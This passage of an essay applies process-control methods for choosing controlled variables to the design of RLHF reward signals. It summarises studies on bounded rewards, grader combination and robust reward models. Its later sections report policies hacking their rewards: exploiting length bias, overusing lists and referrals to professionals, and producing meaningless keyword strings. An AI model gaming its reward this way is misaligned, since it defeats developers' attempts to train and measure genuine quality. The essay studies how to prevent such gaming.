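Halvorsen and colleagues add a fourth measurement to the toy example, the decision x itself. When d rises by 1, the best values of 0.1(x − d), 20x, 10x − 5d and x rise by 0, 20, 5 and 1. One combination that satisfies WF = 0 is the measurement of 20x minus 20 times the measurement of x. Apart from noise, this combination is zero whatever the operator does, so it has the same defect as fractions that add up to 1. An engineer has to check separately that the combination has a gain, meaning that it changes when x changes.

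The null-space method also ignores measurement noise. The measurement 0.1(x − d) satisfies WF = 0 on its own, but noise makes it the worst of the four. An extension of the method chooses the combination least sensitive to noise from all those that cancel the disturbances. In the toy example, this lowers the loss only slightly, from 0.04250 with 20x − 4(10x − 5d) to 0.04247.

The *exact local method* of Halvorsen and colleagues no longer insists on cancelling the disturbances. Write G_y for the gains of the measurements and n for their noise. A controller that holds Wy at its setpoint makes an error in the decisions of

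e = −(WG_y)⁻¹ W(Fd + n),

and the loss is ½ eᵀHe as usual. The term Fd is the movement of the best values, so disturbances and noise enter the formula in the same way, and an engineer can trade one off against the other. The calculation is exact for a quadratic objective and linear measurements, including any correlation between the errors.

Later researchers found an explicit formula for the best weights when any combination is allowed:

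W = G_yᵀ Σ⁻¹, with Σ = F S_d Fᵀ + S_n.

S_d and S_n are the covariance matrices of the disturbances and the noise, so Σ is the covariance of everything that makes a fixed setpoint wrong. The formula gives large weights to measurements that respond strongly to the decision and vary little for other reasons. It also uses the correlations in Σ, so two measurements whose best values move together can partly cancel each other's error.

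For the toy example, with disturbance and noise both of typical size one, the losses are:

| What the controller holds constant | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1(x − d) | 100 |
| x | 2 |
| 20x | 1.0025 |
| 10x − 5d | 0.26 |
| Null-space combination of 20x and 10x − 5d | 0.0425 |
| Best combination of all four | 0.0405 |

(Skogestad's figures for 20x and 10x − 5d were slightly higher because he let the disturbance and the implementation error reach their limits at the same time. Halvorsen and colleagues limit their combined size.)

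Combining measurements cuts the loss to less than a sixth of the loss from the best single measurement. Most of this reduction comes from two measurements, 20x and 10x − 5d, whose best combination has a loss of 0.0406. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala report that in chemical processes, too, a few well-chosen measurements often do nearly as well as all of them.

The two methods look almost equivalent in the table because the noise is small. With ten times as much noise and only the measurements of 20x and 10x − 5d, the null-space combination still cancels the disturbance perfectly, but its loss rises to 4.25. Leaving the decision at zero would give a loss of only 1. The exact local method now adds twice the second measurement to the first, instead of subtracting four times the second. This leaves much of the disturbance uncorrected but reduces the effect of the noise, and the loss is 0.875.

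Choosing which measurements to combine is a large search, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten measurements out of a hundred. Adding a measurement never raises the smallest attainable loss, because the new measurement can be given zero weight. So if the best combination of twelve measurements has a higher loss than a known combination of ten, every combination of ten from those twelve does too, and a search program can skip them all.

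The matrix F usually comes from a model of the plant. An engineer who has records of optimal operation under many conditions can instead look for combinations that hardly varied across them. This method covers only disturbances that occurred during the recorded periods. It also needs a test in which someone changes the decision, because a combination that never varies, even when the decision changes, also looks perfect in the records.

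Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations. In 2017, Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala knew of only one physical experiment, and they thought engineers in industry still chose controlled variables mainly by insight.

### Beyond small deviations

The null-space and exact local methods use gains and curvatures at one operating point, so a combination that works there may work badly after a large disturbance. One way to cover a wider range is to use nonlinear combinations. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala give an example in which the best decision is again x = d, but the measurements are y₁ = d + x/d and y₂ = xd. The combination

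c = y₂ + 2y₁ − y₁² − 1

is zero at x = d for every disturbance other than zero, however large.

Contrary to their claim, holding c at zero does not always lead to the optimum, because c is also zero at x = d(d − 1)². When d is 3, a controller could settle at 12 instead of 3. When d is 2, the two solutions coincide and the gain there is zero, so c fails Skogestad's third requirement at the optimum. A variable can therefore be a poor choice even if it has the right value at every optimum.

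Zhou and colleagues try to prevent both faults in their 2026 work on *global self-optimizing control*, which designs controlled variables for the whole operating range. They simulate many disturbances, compute the best decision for each and record the measurements at that optimum. A neural network f then learns to predict the best decision from the measurements. The controlled variable is

c = x − f(y),

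and holding it at zero keeps the decision equal to the network's prediction.

Training on prediction errors alone is not enough. The measurements may reveal the current decision, and in the training data the current decision is always the best one. The network could therefore predict perfectly by copying it. In operation, c would then be zero whatever the operator did. Zhou and colleagues make three changes to the training:

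- They weight each prediction error by the local curvature, because a given error in the decision loses more where the optimum is sharp.
- They penalise predictions that change when the decision changes, which keeps the gain of c close to one.
- They penalise the second derivative of c, so that c cannot easily bend back to zero at a second, wrong decision. If the gain is one and the second derivative never exceeds 0.5, for example, there is no other solution within four units.

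They tested the changes on two simulated plants. One is the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard test problem, with a varying feed rate and one free decision. The other extracts gold from ore with cyanide in four tanks, and has four decisions and seven disturbances, including the gold price. The table gives losses in the units of each plant's cost function.

| Training | Reactor, average loss | Reactor, largest loss | Gold plant, average loss | Gold plant, largest loss |
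|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.0437 | 0.3022 | 0.0884 | 1.2519 |
| With curvature weights | 0.0079 | 0.0679 | 0.0405 | 0.5133 |
| And the penalty on low gain | 0.0057 | 0.0881 | 0.0334 | 0.9442 |
| And the penalty on second solutions | 0.0042 | 0.0333 | 0.0249 | 0.1272 |

The curvature weights reduce the average loss most. The penalty on second solutions matters more for the largest loss, which falls from 0.94 to 0.13 in the gold plant. The full method took less than three minutes for the reactor, while a program that searched directly for the variable with the lowest loss ran for four days without finding a satisfactory one. However, the comparison leaves out the linear combinations of the exact local method, so it does not show how much a plant gains from the neural network.

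Zhou and colleagues also leave measurement noise out of the design. When they simulated the gold plant over time, they added 0.2 per cent noise and smoothed the readings with a filter that gave each new one-minute reading a weight of one thousandth. This slow filter was acceptable because conditions changed only every 100 hours. In a plant with faster disturbances or worse instruments, a variable that is perfect without noise could perform badly with it, as 0.1(x − d) does in the toy example. Zhou and colleagues suggest training on noisy data as a next step.

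## Designing reward signals with flat optima

Like the engineer, a developer choosing a reward has several imperfect signals available, and the best is the one whose errors lose the least true value. No published work seems to apply self-optimizing control to this choice, so the argument for doing so is based on the loss formulas and has not been tested.

In the closest work, *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to find a controlled variable for a chemical reactor, rather than using self-optimizing control to design a reward. They keep the form c = x − f(y) that Zhou and colleagues used, but train the network f on a simulated reactor whose feed temperature changes continually. The average reward was −0.84, compared with −0.90 for the older training method and −3.23 for a fixed temperature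 setpoint. The reward comes directly from the plant's cost function, so they do not have to choose one.

### What carries over from process control

One of the engineers' rules is that a controller such as a thermostat cannot use a variable that peaks at the optimum. The reverse is true of most rewards, which have to peak there because training maximises them instead of holding them at a setpoint.

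The rule that a signal should respond strongly, relative to its error, survives in a new form. Suppose the reward is aV + E, where a is the rise in reward per point of true value and g is the slope of the error E. The reward's peak then lies g/(aH) away from the true optimum, and

loss ≈ (g/a)² / (2H).

The ratio a/g corresponds to the scaled gain. For a given error slope g, a larger a makes the loss smaller, and in this sense the optimum is flatter in the signal. The bakery's camera has a = 1 and a bonus of g = 0.6 points per ten degrees, which lowers the fruit cake's quality by 0.45 points. A moisture sensor might respond only half as strongly to true quality (a = 0.5) but have a bonus of just g = 0.1 points per ten degrees, so its g/a would be 0.2 and its loss 0.05 points. Rescaling the reward, like changing a thermometer's units, doesn't reduce the loss, because it multiplies a and g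 by the same factor.

Skogestad points out that no measurement inside a plant can reveal a change in prices, so engineers have to add a price correction to the controlled variable from outside. Reward signals have the same limit, with people's wishes in place of prices. If users come to prefer shorter answers, the developer cannot detect the change by measuring the answers and has to collect new judgements.

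### A procedure for choosing a signal

Skogestad's method of computing the loss for each candidate translates into six steps:

1. Choose a trusted measure of true value, such as careful human grading, and keep it out of training.
2. List the candidate signals, including combinations and transformed versions.
3. Score a sample of the policy's own replies with every candidate and with the trusted measure. Estimate how much each candidate rises per point of real improvement, and how much it changes with length, format or tone when quality stays the same.
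4. Drop the candidates with a low ratio of response to error.
5. Train a policy on each remaining candidate, with extra errors of the estimated size added on purpose.
6. Compare the policies on the trusted measure. The loss of each candidate is its shortfall from the best policy that any candidate produced.

Suppose one grader's score rises by 0.8 for each point of true quality and by 0.2 for every extra hundred words. A second grader's score rises by 0.4 and 0.05 for the same changes. If quality has a curvature of 0.1 in length (counted in hundreds of words), the first grader leads to replies 250 words too long and a loss of 0.31 points of quality. The second grader is the better reward even though it is less sensitive to quality, because it leads to replies only 125 words too long and a loss of 0.08 points.

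The fifth step adds the bias at full strength, in both directions, to show how much loss it would cause. This is useful even though a real grader already contains its own errors, because a short trial may not reveal a bias that a long training run would exploit, and the estimates from the third step are uncertain. Egashira and colleagues did this for verifiers by rewarding every answer that contained a certain word. Because training is noisy, each test also needs several runs. Testing five candidates with errors in two directions and three random seeds already takes 30 runs.

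The sample in the third step has to come from the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. The model trained on none of the policy's own replies ranked 76 per cent of pairs correctly on a standard dataset, but only 59 per cent of pairs the policy had written. Training the policy with reward models of this profile worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

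The final comparison needs the policy that the developer intends to train, or one very close to it, because the best reward model can differ between policies. Razin and colleagues found this when they trained several language models with four public reward models. Skogestad's reasoning partly supports using a smaller policy for earlier trials. Engineers need only a rough model of the plant, because they use it to decide which variable to hold and not to calculate exact settings.

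The procedure tests only errors that somebody has thought of. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) separates the problem of bringing a metric closer to the real goal from the problem of stopping people from gaming the difference that remains. The ratio a/g concerns the first. A distant exploit like the coloured batter needs a separate search, just as engineers check separately that a plant can reach its setpoints.

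### Signals held at a target

Some quantities are best at a value between their extremes. Replies can be too short or too long, and a policy can stay too close to its reference model or move too far from it. A developer can set a target for such a quantity, and the setpoint analysis then applies directly.

Skogestad describes companies in the same terms. Managers often hold key performance indicators, such as the time it takes to answer an order, at values that successful firms have reached. A company with such a target stops cutting its response time once it reaches a good level, but a company that tries to minimise response time may keep cutting it even when this harms everything else.

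The simplest way to hold a target is to subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from it, but this leaves an implementation error. Suppose the rest of the reward still rises by 0.2 points per hundred words around the target length, and the penalty is 0.1 times the square of the excess in hundreds of words. The two slopes balance when replies are 100 words too long. Integral action removes this error by applying a penalty per word and raising it as long as the average reply is over the target. A penalty proportional to the distance, like Aggarwal and Welleck's, also holds the target exactly because it has a kink there, provided that the rest of the reward is less steep than the penalty.

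Software can count words exactly, so the remaining error in length is mostly setpoint error. Suppose half of all prompts need 100 words and the other half need 400. With the same curvature as before, a target of 250 words for every reply loses 0.11 points. A target that predicts the best length from the prompt, with a typical error of 50 words, loses 0.013. In Skogestad's example, a runner on a hilly course does better to keep a constant heart rate than a constant speed, because the runner then slows down uphill without having to plan it. A length target set relative to the length of the reference model's reply to the same prompt might work similarly.

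Some loss always remains. Skogestad explains that correcting for a disturbance takes an extra measurement, and every measurement has noise, which acts as another disturbance.

KL divergence from the reference model is a better candidate for a target than β, the weight that controls it. Doubling all rewards doubles the best β but leaves the best KL divergence unchanged. The optimum in KL divergence is also fairly flat. If true reward follows the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues, the fraction of the peak gain lost depends on the ratio of the divergence to its best value, and not on the fitted constants. A divergence 20 per cent above the best value loses 0.4 per cent of the peak gain with reinforcement learning and 0.9 per cent with best-of-n sampling. At twice the best value, the losses are 8 and 17 per cent.

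Finding the best value is harder. In those experiments it hardly depended on policy size, so a target found on a small policy might work for a larger one. But it does depend on the reward model's quality, so a developer who retrains that model can't safely reuse the old target.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, is the weakest of these candidates. Its best value differs greatly between an arithmetic problem and a story, so one target for both has the same fault as a fixed word count. Entropy also does not measure quality, since a policy that chooses evenly between two right answers has the same entropy as one that chooses evenly between two wrong ones. An entropy target can therefore only supplement a reward that training maximises.

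### Bounded and saturating rewards

A developer can also change a reward's shape without changing how it ranks answers, by applying any strictly increasing transformation. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, even if it is a bad one.

Trade-offs do change. Suppose every prompt now earns 5 points, and a change to the policy would raise half of them to 12 and lower the others to 0. The average rises from 5 to 6, so training makes the change. If the developer replaces each reward r with r/(r + 4), which levels off below 1, the average falls from 0.56 to 0.38, and training rejects the change. Saturation makes it more worthwhile to repair bad replies than to push good ones higher. (Best-of-n sampling with a single reward uses only the ranking, so the transformation makes no difference there.)

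The KL penalty turns an upper limit on the reward into a limit on behaviour. The penalised optimum is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. If all rewards lie between 0 and M, then Z is at least 1, and so

π*(y) ≤ π_ref(y) exp(M/β).

With M = 1 and β = 0.2, no reply becomes more than 148 times as likely as before. A reply that the reference model writes once in 100,000 attempts therefore stays below 0.15 per cent of outputs. This limit applies to a worthless reply, however much the reward model overrates it, and also to a brilliant one. Bounded rewards also rule out the failures that heavy-tailed errors make possible.

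Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a particular shape from a definition of success. They call a reply good if it would beat a reference reply, and they want the policy to favour replies in proportion to their chance of being good. Under the Bradley–Terry model this calls for the reward

log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference reply's score. Take one reply with a 99 per cent chance of beating the reference and another with a 99.9 per cent chance. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second reply against the first by 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01, which is closer to what a reader would notice.

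In their experiments, a small PaLM 2 model trained for helpfulness or harmlessness won more often with the transformed reward at every KL divergence they compared. It also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to see a professional. Neither subtracting the reference score nor applying the log-sigmoid helped on its own. For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's replies, so the reward flattens only once a reply is already among the better ones.

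Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that has a fixed range, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses

average of σ(r − r_ref) over several reference replies.

This reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the reply beats one from the starting model. It starts near 0.5, where its curve is steepest, and levels off towards 1.

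The experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and compared the raw reward score with eight ways of treating it. The table gives results after one pass through the data. The win rate is against the starting model, judged by DeepSeek-V3 and corrected for length. MT-Bench scores conversation out of ten.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 4.56 |
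| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid of Wang and colleagues | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| One reward model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The raw score led to severe reward hacking. One policy answered a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and celestial words. Clipping failed just as badly, even though it bounds the reward at any given moment, probably because its limits follow the running mean. A policy that keeps raising its score therefore also raises the upper limit.

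The cap on probabilities cannot explain the success of Preference as Reward. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, and exp(1/0.005) is about 10⁸⁷, so the cap allows any reply. They attribute the method's success to steadier training. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards disrupt its predictions.

Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation, which is that the sigmoid shrinks the reward relative to the KL penalty. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so one point of raw score is worth at most a quarter of a point after the transformation. At the same β, this is like making the KL penalty at least four times as heavy. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 on the raw score also improved the win rate. The log-sigmoid has a slope close to 1 for poor replies, so it gets much less of this benefit. That may be why it did worse here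 than in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who compared policies at similar KL divergences. Comparing Preference as Reward with the raw score at matched KL divergences would show how much the shape itself contributes.

The results on other models and algorithms are mixed. With PPO on Gemma2-9B, training on the raw score drove the win rate to zero, while training on the shaped reward remained stable. Llama3.1-8B collapsed similarly without shaping, but Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and ended near 0.62 with the shaped one, while Qwen's final win rate was slightly higher with the raw score, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group, which undoes any change of scale. Direct preference optimisation, which trains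 on the comparisons without a reward model, reached about 0.74 on the same Llama model.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Preference as Reward, hardly raises the win rate of the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from some point in training). Its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, so stopping at the wrong time matters less than it does with the raw score. In process-control terms, the method makes the optimum flatter with respect to training length. Two other methods that did well, weight averaging and rescaling, performed worse in a second pass through the data, while Preference as Reward performed about as well as before.

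The reward should level off where the reward model stops being informative. Fu and colleagues found that the estimated chance of beating the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. At 0.8 the sigmoid still has a slope of 0.16, almost two thirds of its maximum, so training keeps pushing the policy toward higher scores well into the range where those scores are unreliable. A curve that levels off sooner might do better, but they leave the best rate of saturation as an open question.

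### Combining graders

Averaging several graders reduces errors that they do not share. Suppose two graders respond equally to true quality and have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The best weights are 0.64 and 0.36, in inverse proportion to the variances, and they give a combined error with a standard deviation of 0.24. The loss is proportional to the variance of the error in both the displacement formula and the formula for the KL penalty. The variance falls from 0.09 to 0.058, so the expected loss is 36 per cent lower than with the better grader alone. Equal weights do almost as well, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

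This is the simplest form of the exact local method. If the graders respond to quality by different amounts, each grader's weight is proportional to its response divided by its variance.

Correlation between the graders' errors quickly reduces the gain from combining them. At a correlation of 0.5, the best combination reduces the variance by only 8 per cent, and at 0.75 the best weight on the second grader is zero. Adding more graders does not remove the error they share. Ten graders that each have an independent error of 0.3 and a common error of 0.2 have a combined error of 0.22, and no number of graders will bring it below 0.2.

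In practice, graders are likely to share errors. Two language models that learned from similar text may both give long answers higher scores, and two reward models trained on the same comparisons both reflect the habits of the same annotators. Reviewing earlier work, Fu and colleagues note that groups of reward models reduce over-optimisation but that correlated errors can persist. The five models in their weight-averaging comparison differed only in learning rate and random seed, which may be why the average began to fail in the second pass. A developer gains more from a second grader that makes different errors, even if it is less accurate, such as a program that checks facts alongside a model that judges style.

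Averaging suits graders that measure the same thing. When graders measure different things, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. Wang and colleagues compare a reply that has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each count with one that has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. The raw scores add up to the same total for both replies. The log-sigmoid scores add up to the logarithm of the product of the chances. If the two judgements are independent, this product is the chance that the reply is good on both counts, which is 0.81 for the first reply and 0.45 for the second. With β = 1, training raises the odds of the first reply over the second by a factor of 1.8.

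In their experiments, this sum increased the share of replies that beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The improvement appeared even in policies close to the starting model, where reward hacking is rare, so the way the scores are combined matters apart from its effect on hacking. The advantage over raw scores grew further from the starting model, as the policies trained on raw scores began to hack the reward.

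### Reward models trained for robustness

Developers can also train the reward model to give fewer extreme scores, instead of reshaping the scores. The Bradley–Terry loss encourages extreme scores because widening the gap between two correctly ranked replies always lowers the loss, even if one reply is only slightly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows this effect in reward models that learn from graded judgements. Without regularisation, the scores of both preferred and rejected replies grew to extreme values during training. A penalty on the thresholds between grades kept the scores stable.

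Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace over-optimisation mainly to excessive variation in the lengths of the vectors that the reward model uses to represent replies. They add a penalty that keeps the sum of the rewards in each training batch close to zero. This discourages a single abnormally large reward, although a large positive and a large negative reward could still cancel out.

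In four tests of over-optimisation, the penalty consistently made reward models more robust on unfamiliar inputs. Hong and colleagues also report that their reward models with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier models of that size by more than 5 per cent on complex preference tasks. Policies trained with these models wrote replies 40 per cent shorter on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions, and their win rate rose by 7 per cent. The shorter replies and higher win rate together are good evidence against a familiar kind of hacking, in which a policy exploits a length bias by writing longer replies.

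*reWordBench* (2025) proposes flattening the reward more directly, by training the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Paraphrases with very different scores are the sharp pairs that Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the policy away from, and this training removes them from the reward model itself. It also helped with text changes that were not paraphrases, roughly halving the damage from them on a difficult set of conversations. Policies trained with the more robust model won up to 59 per cent of comparisons against policies trained with an ordinary one.

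Not every regulariser works. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, a penalty on the squared size of the rewards during reward-model training left the policy with a win rate of zero. Lambert observes that many regularisation techniques other than the KL distance appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. A reward model that gives every reply the same score is trivially robust to paraphrasing, so *reWordBench* measures quality as well as robustness.

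### Slow learning on flat rewards

A reward can also be too flat for the policy to learn much from. Razin and colleagues measure this flatness by the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward across the current policy's replies to the same prompt. If all likely replies get nearly the same reward, the gradient almost vanishes, however the reward model scores unlikely ones.

They prove that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. With a thousandth of the variance, this minimum time is ten times as long. The bound applies to true reward as well as to proxy reward. It also holds for a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly, because accuracy depends on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them. They further prove that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can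 raise true reward quickly, provided that it strongly favours one sufficiently good reply. (In best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.)

In their experiments, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model in place of human judgement and trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on several proxy rewards. One proxy had perfect accuracy but low variance, because they had moved the true scores closer together without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale.

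| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's own replies | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned half from the policy's replies | 0.555 | 64% |
| Learned from none of the policy's replies | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True scores pressed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate but flat reward raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy even raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. That advantage disappeared with longer training, as true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

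After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. Accuracy alone had a weak or negative correlation with that gain, while the average of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. These coefficients come from only a handful of rewards, but the pattern is what we would expect from the ratio a/g, since a useful reward has to separate replies for the right reason. A further experiment with four public reward models shows what happens when a reward separates replies but not for the right reason. The least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy, and its own reward rose the most, but without a matching rise in true reward.

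Dividing rewards by their spread within a group, as GRPO does, should speed up learning when all the scores are close together. But it cannot recover differences between responses that the scores no longer capture. If the scores differ mostly because of the grader's noise, the division magnifies the noise as much as the signal.

A reward therefore needs to be steep where the policy starts and flat where it should stop. Preference as Reward has this shape because the reference score it subtracts comes from the starting model, which puts the first replies on the steepest part of the curve. Fu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid three times as steep, with its midpoint three points higher. The slope of this sigmoid at the starting model's level is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the standard version. With the steeper sigmoid, the policy improved slowly at first, crossed the steep part abruptly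 and began to hack the reward later in training.
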